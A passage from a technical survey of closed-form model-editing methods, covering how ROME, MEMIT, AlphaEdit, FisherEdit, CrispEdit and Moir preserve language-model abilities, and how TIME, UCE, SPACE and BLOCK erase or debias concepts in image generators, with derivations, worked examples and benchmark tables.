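If a name accounts for one in a million of the sampled keys, it contributes roughly a millionth of C, and changing its output has almost no effect on the objective. That output is protected mainly when the name's key overlaps with directions that common text uses. Meng and colleagues justify the sampling by assuming that the keys a matrix has stored look like a random sample of its inputs. This assumption is doubtful for facts, since a model can hold precise information about a town that ordinary text rarely mentions. If the sample contains no computer code, C has eigenvalues near zero in the directions that only code uses, and the formula will push changes into them.

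The preservation term also measures change only at the output of one matrix, so it does not account for how later layers use that output. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, a small shift in the matrix's output can reverse their order. A much larger shift may leave a confident answer unchanged, yet the term penalizes it more.

Nor does the term distinguish between directions in the output, although some affect the model's predictions far more than others. The obvious remedy is a matrix G that puts a high price on the sensitive directions, which turns the term into tr(G ΔW C ΔWᵀ). Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, prove that this makes no difference to an edit that must reach its targets exactly. Setting the derivative to zero under the condition ΔW K₁ = R, and absorbing constants into Λ, gives

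G ΔW C = ΛK₁ᵀ, and so ΔW = G⁻¹ΛK₁ᵀC⁻¹.

The condition forces G⁻¹Λ to equal R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹, which leaves

ΔW = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹.

G cancels, leaving the formula that EMMET uses for batches and ROME uses for single edits. With one edit, the target value fixes the residual r, so the best update has the form r bᵀ and its objective value is (rᵀGr)(bᵀCb). The factor rᵀGr is constant, so of the two matrices only C affects the choice of b.

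Kwon and colleagues bring MEMIT under the proposition only in the limit where the weight on preservation goes to zero. MEMIT's formula has no G because its objective contains none. Adding G to the penalty at an ordinary weight would change the edit, because an edit found with a soft objective can fall short of the target by different amounts in different output directions. The proof also requires the cost to factor into an input part and an output part.

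C protects the matrix's current outputs, right or wrong, to the extent that the sample uses their keys. It has no entry for a particular fact, but an editor who wants to protect one subject can add that subject's key to C with extra weight. Suppose (0, 1) is the key for another Seattle landmark, and the editor adds 15 copies of it to diag(4, 1). C becomes diag(4, 16) and ROME's update becomes (1.6, 0.4). This reduces the change in the landmark's output from 1.6 to 0.4, but increases the change in the output for (1, 0) from 0.4 to 1.6. Editors of image generators do something similar when they list concepts to preserve. A rule such as "do not reveal private addresses" is harder to protect this way because no single key represents it.

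### AlphaEdit's projection

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. The edit may only use input directions orthogonal to every key in K₀. These directions form the *null space* of the sampled keys, so the edit cannot change the output for any of them.

To find the null space, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of C and discards every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above zero. The rest become the columns of a matrix Û, and

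P = ÛÛᵀ

is the projection onto the directions that remain. Working with C instead of K₀ gives the same directions, since uᵀCu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖² is zero only if u is at right angles to every sampled key. It is also cheaper. Fang and colleagues follow common practice in taking K₀ from 100,000 subject–relation–object triples from Wikipedia, so K₀ has 100,000 columns, while C for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 14,336.

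Every sampled key satisfies Pk = 0. If the update has the form ΔW = ΔP for some matrix Δ, then

ΔW K₀ = ΔPK₀ = 0, and (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀.

This is AlphaEdit's guarantee. It makes the penalty on K₀ redundant, so Fang and colleagues drop that penalty and minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖²,

where the second term keeps the update small. The solution is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

For edits made in sequence, another term penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits. P doesn't depend on the facts being edited, so the editor computes it once and reuses it.

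In the example, if AlphaEdit protects only the first direction, P = diag(0, 1). If the edit must still reach its target exactly, the update is (0, 2). The whole change falls on the unprotected direction, so the output for (1, 0) stays at 1 and the output for (0, 1) rises from 0 to 2. With C = diag(4, 1), the squared change in the old outputs is 4, compared with 3.2 for ROME, which minimises this quantity. AlphaEdit's published formula also includes the penalty on ‖ΔP‖², which would stop this edit halfway, at (0, 1), with an output of 2 for the edited key.

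Where the guarantee holds exactly, it is stronger than a small value of the preservation term. If every key in a passage of text is one of the sampled keys in K₀ or a linear combination of them, the edited layer gives the same outputs as before. The later layers then receive the same inputs, so the model's predictions for that passage are identical. The guarantee does not cover any other keys.

The projection can also interfere with the edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* notes that an edit loses strength when its key has a large component in the protected directions. If the key in the example were (1, 0.1), with the first direction still protected, the old output would still be 1, and an exact edit to 3 would need an update of (0, 20). That update would also change the output for (0, 1) from 0 to 20. With AlphaEdit's penalty on update size, the edit would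 make about 1% of the requested change.

### The eigenvalue cut-off

AlphaEdit's guarantee requires a null space, but a large sample of text usually leaves none. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out that C typically has full rank, so no direction is orthogonal to every sampled key. The only update that satisfies the guarantee is then ΔW = 0. ROME requires C to have full rank because it uses the inverse of C.

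Fang and colleagues deal with this by treating eigenvalues below 10⁻² as if they were zero. P then keeps some directions that the sampled keys do use, though only slightly. Writing τ for the cut-off, the change to the old outputs is

‖ΔW K₀‖² = Σ cᵢ‖ΔW uᵢ‖² ≤ τ‖ΔW‖²,

where the sum runs over the directions with cᵢ below τ. (If C is an average over keys, the left-hand side is the average squared change.) The promise of no change has become an upper limit that grows with the square of the update's size. Fang and colleagues added the penalty on ‖ΔP‖² for stable convergence, but with an approximate null space it also does part of the work of preservation.

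The penalty on the edit's size may account for most of what AlphaEdit preserves. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined AlphaEdit's default projection on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it close to the identity matrix. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cut-off, so the projection P removed almost nothing. When they switched the projection off but kept the size penalty, efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly changed at most of the penalty weights they tried. With the projection on, varying the penalty's weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10 changed all three measures a great deal, and the edits collapsed when the penalty was weak.

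When Yang and colleagues lowered the cut-off τ to protect more directions, specificity improved but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply, because the projection removed some directions that the edit needed. Liu and colleagues measured the change in the old outputs directly on Llama-3-8B. It was often larger under AlphaEdit than under MEMIT, and it grew as edits accumulated. They propose keeping the projection and restoring the penalty on K₀ to the objective.

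The FisherEdit method gives up the projection and C altogether, and puts a separate price on each weight:

λ‖√F ⊙ ΔW‖².

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ. Changing a weight that has a large effect on predictions therefore incurs a large penalty. The problem is still quadratic, so it still has a closed form, but each row of the matrix needs its own solution because each row has its own penalties. The penalty no longer factors into an input part and an output part, so information about the outputs does not cancel here.

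FisherEdit's gains over AlphaEdit are modest. After a sequence of CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity was 75.7% with FisherEdit and 73.3% with AlphaEdit, and generalisation was 90.9% and 90.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the gain in generalisation was larger, from 64.2% to 71.1%, but specificity barely changed. Yang and colleagues estimate F from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so FisherEdit also depends on a choice of text. AlphaEdit does not update its choice as editing goes on. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that the projection comes from one fixed sample.

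### Which text C comes from

Since 2022 most editing methods have computed C from Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of changing only that source. They used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose pretraining data is public, so they could build C from text in the same proportions as that data. The mix is 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and 0.1% Wikipedia.

They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch with MEMIT and tested abilities unrelated to the edited facts, using GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which checks whether the code a model writes runs correctly.

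| Source of C, 2,000 MEMIT edits | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 59.2% | 77.3% | 39.0% |
| Wikipedia, usual sample | 52.7% | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| Wikipedia, from the Dolma corpus | 55.0% | 37.8% | 23.2% |
| Pretraining mix | 55.2% | 48.5% | 23.8% |
| Text the model generated | 54.8% | 48.3% | 26.8% |

With the usual C, the edits lower the model's mathematics score by more than half and its coding score by nearly two thirds, but they reduce its general knowledge much less. This would be expected if Wikipedia text leaves the directions used for mathematics and code unprotected. The other rows support that explanation for mathematics, since a second sample of Wikipedia text helps little and the pretraining mix helps a lot.

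The coding results fit less well. Switching from one sample of Wikipedia to another raises HumanEval from 14.0% to 23.2%, nearly the 23.8% reached with the full mix. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the model had one attempt at each, so that difference is a single problem. The code in the pretraining mix therefore cannot account for most of the improvement. The samples also differed in size, with about 55 million tokens in the usual one and 100,000 from each of the mix's five sources.

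Using the pretraining mix instead of Wikipedia improved preservation but lowered the editing scores. Efficacy fell from 82.9% to 78.7%, generalisation from 44.3% to 38.3% and specificity from 48.1% to 45.4%. Efficacy and generalisation here are the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first, a stricter test than CounterFact's usual comparison of two probabilities. The better C also did not protect the model from a large batch of edits. After a batch of 5,000, GSM8K accuracy was 5.1% with the mix and 0.9% with Wikipedia.

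Few developers publish their pretraining data, and later training on instructions and preferences changes how a model processes its inputs. Kwon and colleagues therefore propose Moir, which computes C from text the model generates. The method picks a random token from the vocabulary, has the model continue from it for up to 256 tokens, repeats this 100,000 times and collects the keys. Generating the text takes about two hours per model, and the resulting C can be used in MEMIT, AlphaEdit or any other editor that requires it.

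The random token makes the samples more varied. When OLMo-2 started from its ordinary beginning-of-text marker, more than half of the samples opened with the marker for the assistant's turn, and many went on to solve a made-up mathematics problem or refuse a made-up request. With one random token in front, the samples included SQL, C++, French, proofs and sports reports. The average preservation score (a harmonic mean over six benchmarks) was 0.607 with one random token, 0.565 with four and 0.544 with the ordinary marker.

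The most striking result is for AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B. The model solved 88.2% of GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 edits in one batch, it solved 79.9% with C from its own text and 10.9% with C from Wikipedia. The source of C made almost no difference on OLMo-2 (75.5% with its own text, 74.5% with Wikipedia) or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (71.6% and 71.8%). This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that the projection did little on Llama 3. The effect of the choice of text in AlphaEdit therefore depends on the model, and probably on the cut-off, which Kwon and colleagues chose separately for each model from values between 0.0005 and 0.02.

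A high score after editing can also mean that the edits changed little. In the Qwen3 runs with 10,000 edits, GSM8K was 75.9% with self-generated text and 2.6% with Wikipedia, but efficacy, the share of edits that succeed, was lower with self-generated text (47.4% against 62.0%). On OLMo-2, where 20,000 edits barely changed mathematics scores, efficacy with the Wikipedia C was only 24.9%. A fair comparison of sources for C would hold efficacy equal, for example by adjusting the weight on preservation until the same share of edits succeeds.

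Self-generated text has limits of its own. If heavy preference training has narrowed what a model writes, the sample will miss rarer abilities, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested only instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sample also still weights everything by frequency. An editor can change that, because C is a sum: C matrices from several sources combine as

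C = w₁C⁽¹⁾ + w₂C⁽²⁾ + …

with any weights, and without running the text again. Mathematics supplies 0.6% of the OLMo-2 mix, but someone who is editing a mathematics tutor could give it half. The weights then express what the editor cares about instead of what the model happened to read. They also affect how well an edit carries over to other wordings, so they need testing on both counts.

### Preserving measured loss

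*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) aims to preserve the model's loss instead of the output of one matrix. The editor supplies a capability dataset, which is text that represents what the model should still do well. The method then searches for weight changes that make the edit succeed while keeping the loss on that dataset nearly the same.

For a small weight change Δθ, the quantity to keep small is approximately ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H measures the curvature of the loss. Moving the weights in a low-curvature direction hardly changes the model's behaviour on the capability data. An ordinary Taylor expansion of the loss also has a linear term, which disappears only if training has reached a minimum. Ikram and colleagues avoid assuming that it has by using a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss and leaves the Gauss–Newton Hessian as the curvature matrix.

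The curvature matrix is far too large to store for a language model, so CrispEdit approximates it, layer by layer, with two smaller matrices. The first, C, is computed on the capability data. The second, S, is the average of ggᵀ, where g measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each component of the edited matrix's output. The curvature for a change that links one input direction to one output direction is the product of an eigenvalue of C and an eigenvalue of S. CrispEdit blocks the change if this product exceeds a cut-off.

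Suppose C = diag(4, 1) as before, but the matrix now has two outputs, with S = diag(1, 0.01), so predictions depend far more on the first output than on the second. Multiplying the diagonal entries of C by those of S gives 4 and 1 for the first output, and 0.04 and 0.01 for the second. A cut-off of 0.5 rules out changes to either weight for the first output but allows changes to both weights for the second. A null-space edit that protects the first input would instead rule out changes to the weights from that input to both outputs.

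Ikram and colleagues prove the general version of this. For a single layer, every update that leaves the outputs for the capability data unchanged has zero curvature, so AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside the set of updates that CrispEdit allows. The proof concerns exact null spaces, but AlphaEdit uses a loose cut-off in practice because an exact one would leave too little room to edit. The proof is therefore consistent with the finding that AlphaEdit's projection removes almost nothing.

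The output side cancels out of ROME's formula, but it matters in CrispEdit because CrispEdit has no fixed target value. CrispEdit lowers the loss on the new answers by gradient descent and projects every step onto the low-curvature directions, so it can find a change in the output that barely raises the loss on the capability data. Because it uses this iterative search, CrispEdit is not a closed-form edit.

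The table compares it with AlphaEdit after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the first two rows, another language model graded the model's free-form answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| 3,000 CounterFact edits | No edit | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, prompt in question-and-answer format | 1.2% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| New answer, plain prompt | 0.3% | 50.5% | 38.4% |
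| MMLU | 69.5% | 47.4% | 69.3% |
| IFEval | 69.3% | 32.9% | 67.5% |
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 37.5% | 76.5% |
| Specificity | 89.4% | 69.1% | 55.2% |

CrispEdit kept all three general abilities close to their original level. Once the curvature statistics were stored, it took about three minutes, compared with nearly six hours for AlphaEdit. Each benchmark score is based on 200 examples, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps between the methods are far larger.

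CrispEdit probably preserves mathematical ability because it uses curvature, not just because it uses gradient descent. An older method, Adam-NSCL, also projects each gradient step but takes its directions from the key covariance alone, and on the same edits the model's GSM8K score fell to 16.5%. In a small image classifier, where Ikram and colleagues could compute the curvature exactly, projections based on curvature also gave a better balance between old and new tasks than projections based on the covariance. CrispEdit's statistics came from Wikipedia, yet the edited model kept its mathematical ability. Wikipedia's narrowness is therefore not enough by itself to explain the losses that Kwon and colleagues saw, because what the editor computes from the text also matters.

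The last row of the table shows the main drawback. Specificity on neighbouring subjects was 14 points lower than with AlphaEdit, even though the benchmarks show almost no damage. A model can have low average loss on general text and still make errors about a few similar subjects, just as it can with a small preservation term. The edits were also less reliable outside the question-and-answer format. On WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata, 28.4% of edits held with a plain prompt, compared with 73.9% for AlphaEdit.

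The cut-off needs tuning for each task. CrispEdit sets it as the share of total curvature to protect. With CounterFact edits, lowering this share from 90% to 50% reduced the GSM8K score from 76.5% to 43.5%. With zsRE edits, raising it from 70% to 99% reduced the edit success rate in question-and-answer format from 80.5% to 37.8%. General abilities fell more on the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct than on Llama 3. After 3,000 zsRE edits, Qwen's score fell from 48.3% to 32.8% on IFEval and from 52.0% to 42.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

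## Computing a concept edit in an image generator

ROME has to search for a vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris". An editor of an image generator can skip that search, because a more explicit prompt supplies the target value. To make a model draw blue roses by default, TIME, a method from Orgad and colleagues, runs "a pack of blue roses" through the text encoder, records what the old matrices output, and uses those outputs as the targets for "a pack of roses". Once the editor has chosen the two prompts, TIME needs no gradient descent.

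### Why the text embedding is the input to edit

For a position in the unfinished image with feature vector q, a cross-attention layer gives token i a weight proportional to

exp(qᵀW_K cᵢ / √m),

where cᵢ is the token's embedding and m is the number of entries in W_K cᵢ.

The exponential makes the layer nonlinear, but it comes after the multiplication by W_K. Setting targets for W_K c and W_V c instead of the finished picture therefore gives a linear problem for each matrix. Every cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the same c, so one pair of prompts supplies the inputs for editing them all.

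The encoder mixes information between tokens, so "roses" has a different embedding after "blue" than after "of". TIME pairs each token of the short prompt with the same token in the long one and uses its embedding in the long prompt, cᵢ*, to compute the target value W cᵢ* for the short prompt's token. TIME discards the embedding of "blue", which has no match in the short prompt, but the embedding of "roses" still carries information from "blue".

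### TIME's objective and solution

For each matrix W, TIME finds the change ΔW that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(W + ΔW)cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

Papers on image editing usually write W for the new matrix and W_old for the old one, so the last term appears there as λ‖W − W_old‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW = (Σᵢ W(cᵢ* − cᵢ)cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

This is MEMIT's formula with λI in place of C₀. The penalty treats every input direction alike, whether or not any word uses it.

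W factors out on the left of this expression, leaving ΔW = WA, where the matrix A depends only on the embeddings and λ. The new output for any c is then W(c + Ac), and A is the same for W_K and W_V in every layer, so the edited generator produces from c exactly what the original would produce from c + Ac. The edit is equivalent to one linear change to the prompt's embeddings. It can redirect a phrase to images the model can already generate, but it cannot enable the model to generate new ones. Consistent with this, Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the unedited model's success with the explicit prompt and TIME's success.

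The evaluation of TIME covered 104 edits, each with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring prompts that should not. It used 24 images per prompt and classified each image by which of two descriptions scored higher under CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Efficacy was 88.1%, compared with 10.5% before the edit and 98.1% when the unedited model received the explicit prompt. Generalisation, measured on the related prompts, was 69.0%, and specificity, measured on the neighbouring prompts, fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. These results used λ = 0.1, but the best value depends on the edit. In one edit meant to put cows on a beach, a small λ also put goats there, while a large λ failed to move cows in paintings.

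### UCE's preserve list

Gandikota and colleagues point out that an edit to make doctors female may also change teachers, and that TIME's penalty gives the editor no way to protect teachers in particular. UCE adds a list P of concepts to preserve. With E for the set of concepts to edit and vᵢ* for their target values, the objective is

Σ_{i∈E} ‖(W + ΔW)cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖ΔW cⱼ‖²,

and the new matrix is

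W + ΔW = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

If the two lists together contain fewer concepts than an embedding has entries, the second bracket has no inverse. UCE solves this by also preserving the coordinate directions e₁, e₂, …, each with a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere.

UCE is equivalent to TIME when its preserve list contains only the coordinate directions eⱼ, each with weight λ. ΔW eⱼ is column j of ΔW, so preserving these directions adds λΣⱼ‖ΔW eⱼ‖² = λ‖ΔW‖² to the objective, which is the same penalty TIME uses.

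To recover MEMIT, write C₀ for Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ and solve for the change instead of the new matrix:

ΔW = (Σ_E (vᵢ* − Wcᵢ)cᵢᵀ)(C₀ + Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT computes C₀ from a sample of ordinary text, where common words dominate, whereas UCE computes it from a list, where an obscure painter counts as much as a famous one if their embeddings have similar lengths.

The two-dimensional example from the earlier sections shows the effect of adding a concept to the preserve list. Let W = (1, 0) and λ = 1. The embedding of "doctor" is (1, 1), with a target of 3, and the embedding of "teacher" is (0, 1). TIME's update of (0.67, 0.67) raises the output for "doctor" from 1 to 2.33 and the output for "teacher" from 0 to 0.67. With "teacher" on the preserve list, the update is (0.8, 0.4). The output for "teacher" now rises only to 0.4 and the output for "doctor" still reaches 2.2, but the output for an unlisted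 concept at (1, 0) changes by 0.8 instead of 0.67.

The right length for the list has to be found by experiment. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 10 artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep the remaining artists' styles almost unchanged. Later users have often listed far fewer. *SHIFT* (2026), for example, preserves Monet, Rembrandt and Warhol when it uses UCE to erase Van Gogh from the image model Flux.1.

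### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

UCE's three uses differ only in the target value.

| Use | Concept to edit | Target value |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | An artist's name, such as "Kelly McKernan" | W c for "art" |
| Moderating | "nudity" | W c for the empty prompt |
| Debiasing | "doctor" | W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …) |

When a concept has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement. In the third row, a₁, a₂ and so on are the embeddings of attributes such as "male" and "female", and the numbers α set how much of each to add. All three kinds of request can go into one set E, which a single calculation handles.

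"Erasing" overstates what the formula does. The edit breaks the link between the artist's name and the style, but it doesn't change the layers that produce the style. Every target in the table has the form W times some embedding, so the edit is again a linear change to the embeddings, and for almost any choice of concepts that change has an inverse. Some altered embedding therefore still makes the edited model produce the old style.

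Debiasing needs more than the formula, because nobody knows in advance which α makes half of the doctors women. UCE finds it in a loop:

1. Generate images for each profession and let CLIP count how often each attribute appears.
2. If every attribute's share is within 5 percentage points of the desired one, move the profession from the edit list to the preserve list.
3. For each remaining profession, set the strengths α in proportion to the gap between the current and desired shares.
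4. Compute new matrices W_K and W_V from the formula and start again, until the edit list is empty.

Step 3 of the published pseudocode subtracts the desired share of an attribute from its current share. With a positive step size, this would add more of an attribute that is already too common, so a working version needs the opposite sign.

The objective has no term for the share of women in the images. The formula returns the exact optimum for any α, even one that leaves 90% of doctors male. That imbalance is visible only in the generated images, which the loop classifies with CLIP, so the loop adjusts the edit towards balance as CLIP measures it. Gandikota and colleagues consider CLIP too error-prone at classifying race to report figures for racial balance, yet the loop as they describe it relies on CLIP to set the strengths.

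TIME's procedure for gender also generates images, but uses them to adjust λ. For each profession, Orgad and colleagues ran a binary search for the λ that gave equal numbers of men and women on a validation prompt. They measured deviation from an even split on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means everyone shown has the same gender. On test prompts, the mean deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Some professions overshot an even split, such as teachers, where the share of women went from 84.8% to 35.2%. When they edited all the professions together with one λ, the mean deviation fell only to 0.48, because changing one profession changed others.

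### UCE's results in 2023

Gandikota and colleagues tested the limits of erasure on Stable Diffusion with a pool of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. They then generated images for 30,000 everyday captions. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well the images match their captions. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real photographs, so a lower FID is better.

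| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

General image quality, measured on captions of ordinary scenes rather than paintings, held steady through 100 erasures but had collapsed by 500, so the damage had spread well beyond the artists' names. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its visual abilities. But each extra erasure also shortens the preserve list, which is a simpler possible cause, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

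Objects were easier to erase. UCE removed ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and French horns, one at a time and without a preserve list. Before the edits, an image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of images. Afterwards, it recognised the erased object in only 2.6% of the images meant to show it, while its accuracy on the other nine kinds rose slightly, to 79.8%. Garbage trucks had the highest recognition rate after erasure, at 14.8%.

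On 35 professions, the mean gender deviation fell from 0.67 to 0.22, or from about 83% of one gender to about 61%. In the same comparison, TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preserve list. The loop's tolerance of 5 percentage points corresponds to a deviation of 0.10, so the final mean was more than twice what the stopping rule allows for each profession. Later edits may have disturbed professions that had already passed, or the validation images may not have been representative. The deviation for developers fell only from 0.90 to 0.51, and for counselors it rose from 0.06 to 0.40.

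Gandikota and colleagues also report biases that arise when concepts combine. Images of "a black person" were 48% male, but images of "a native american person" were 96% male, so adding "native american" to balance race in a profession's images would also make them more male. Images of "person" were 50% male, and images of "successful person" were 88% male. Balancing the projection for one word does not balance the phrases that contain it, so an editor who checks only the word will miss the bias.

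### Sparse updates for larger models

UCE works less well on Stable Diffusion XL, whose cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V have 340 million entries in total, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *EMPTY SPACE*, tried to erase Van Gogh's style from the larger model with UCE, but CLIP still recognised the style in 86% of the images. Giving the erasure term more weight did not help, because the images stopped matching the prompt before the style disappeared.

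Their method, SPACE, keeps UCE's objective and adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the new matrix. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so no single formula gives the minimum. SPACE approaches it in up to 1,000 rounds, and each round has its own formula. The method takes a step down the gradient of UCE's objective and then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount a:

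x → sign(x) · max(|x| − a, 0).

With a = 0.1, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25, and an entry of −0.06 becomes zero. The combined problem is convex, so the procedure converges to the global minimum. It takes less than two minutes on one GPU and sets 80–90% of the cross-attention entries to zero, which shrinks the file of edited weights from 630 to 188 megabytes.

After SPACE erased Van Gogh, CLIP still recognised his style in 72% of images. The CLIP score for his name fell from 33.8 to 30.0, compared with 33.6 after UCE's edit. SPACE's edit also weakened other painters' styles, and recognition of Picasso's fell from 100% to 58%. For nudity, Novello and Tonello used 142 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The unedited model produced 61 images with nudity, compared with 37 after UCE's edit and 16 after SPACE's. The two methods used different wordings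 of the edit request, because the wording that suited SPACE made UCE's results worse.

Without the sparsity penalty, 1,000 rounds gave much the same pictures as UCE, so the improvement comes from the penalty, not the repetition. UCE minimises its objective exactly, so SPACE must fit the same targets less closely, yet it removes the style better. On this model, the distance between W c for "Van Gogh" and W c for "art" is therefore a poor measure of how much of Van Gogh's style remains in the picture. Novello and Tonello choose the penalty's strength by a grid search over the results, so SPACE also relies on measured behaviour to set a number that its objective doesn't determine.

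### Newer image models

Many open image models released since 2024, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, are instead diffusion transformers, which process text and image tokens together in one stack of layers. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that these models update the text embeddings at every layer, whereas older models compute them once. This removes the main reason for editing W_K and W_V. By the twentieth layer, the vector for "Van Gogh" is no longer the encoder's embedding, so an edit based on that embedding may not match the layer's input.

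Researchers disagree about how to erase concepts from Flux. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) lists UCE among the methods that do not apply directly to Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, because these models lack separate cross-attention layers and combine two text encoders. The paper's own method changes only one of the encoders, which nearly halves nudity in Flux images. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) follows UCE in moving the edit to certain embedding layers of Flux. It also replaces UCE's short list of concepts to preserve with a preservation term over tokens from 30,000 image captions, similar to how MEMIT uses Wikipedia. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a null-space edit to Flux instead.

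Kumar and colleagues compared UCE with their own method, BLOCK, on both models and on two sizes of Infinity. Infinity generates images piece by piece but still has cross-attention with fixed text embeddings. BLOCK trains a replacement for the layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model, then redirects the features that a concept activates. Their removal score is the share of images in which another AI model, LLaVA, does not recognise the concept requested in the prompt. The "no edit" columns below are calculated from their figures for how often LLaVA recognised concepts in unedited images.

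| Removal score | Style, no edit | Style, UCE | Style, BLOCK | Object, no edit | Object, UCE | Object, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% | 5.7% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| Flux | 68.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% | 4.7% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2% | 68.6% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8% | 76.8% | 85.4% | 3.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% |

UCE appears to have removed no styles from Flux. It scored 67.4%, but Flux seldom renders the requested style recognisably even without an edit. UCE did much better with objects, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it removed more of them than BLOCK, although LLaVA then recognised the other objects less often (82.2% against 93.0%).

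On the I2P prompts, a detector found 605 instances of nudity in images from unedited Flux, 173 after UCE and 153 after BLOCK. FID rose from 21.3 to 30.7 after UCE and to 22.8 after BLOCK. But UCE is faster. It takes about half a second per concept after a few seconds of preparation, while BLOCK first needs about an hour and a half of training on Flux.

Much of the recent work on these models has returned to training. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to move away from what the original model would draw for an unsafe prompt and towards what it would draw for a safe one. For those who still want to edit a projection, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) suggests that W_V matters more than W_K. Swapping the W_K outputs for "cat" and "dog" in Flux changed the pictures little, while swapping the W_V outputs turned one animal into the other.

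## Testing the edit under other wordings and in its consequences

An edit's objective has no term for whether the model uses the new fact when it answers a question, when the conversation mentions the old answer, or when it draws a conclusion that depends on the new fact. Each case needs a separate test, because an edit that passes one often fails another.

### Why an edit reaches a paraphrase

The edit works on a paraphrase if the subject's key stays close enough to k∗ that the edited matrix returns nearly the target value, and if the later layers turn that output into the new answer even though the rest of the sentence has changed.

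The key changes little when the prompt is reworded, because only the words before the name can alter it, and their effect is small. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared the keys that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produces when the same fact appears as a statement, a question or an instruction. The keys' average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was between 0.88 and 0.92. The average for keys from two different subjects was 0.04.

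How much of the edit survives a small shift in the key depends on what the edit preserves. An exact rank-one edit changes the output for a key k by the residual times bᵀk, where bᵀk∗ = 1. If a new wording turns k∗ into k∗ + δ, the matrix makes a fraction 1 + bᵀδ of the requested change. In the two-dimensional example, k∗ is (1, 1) and the requested change is 2:

| Edit | ΔW | Change for key (1, 0.8) | Change for key (0.8, 1) |
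|---|---|---|---|
| C = diag(4, 1) | (0.4, 1.6) | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Identity in place of C | (1, 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Null-space edit | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 2 |

The edits that protect ordinary text put most or all of the change on the second input. They lose the most effect when a new wording weakens that input, and the least when it weakens the first. Protecting ordinary text therefore reduces generalisation only if rewording moves keys along directions that ordinary text seldom uses, and only measurements on a real model can show whether it does.

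### The Covariance Trap

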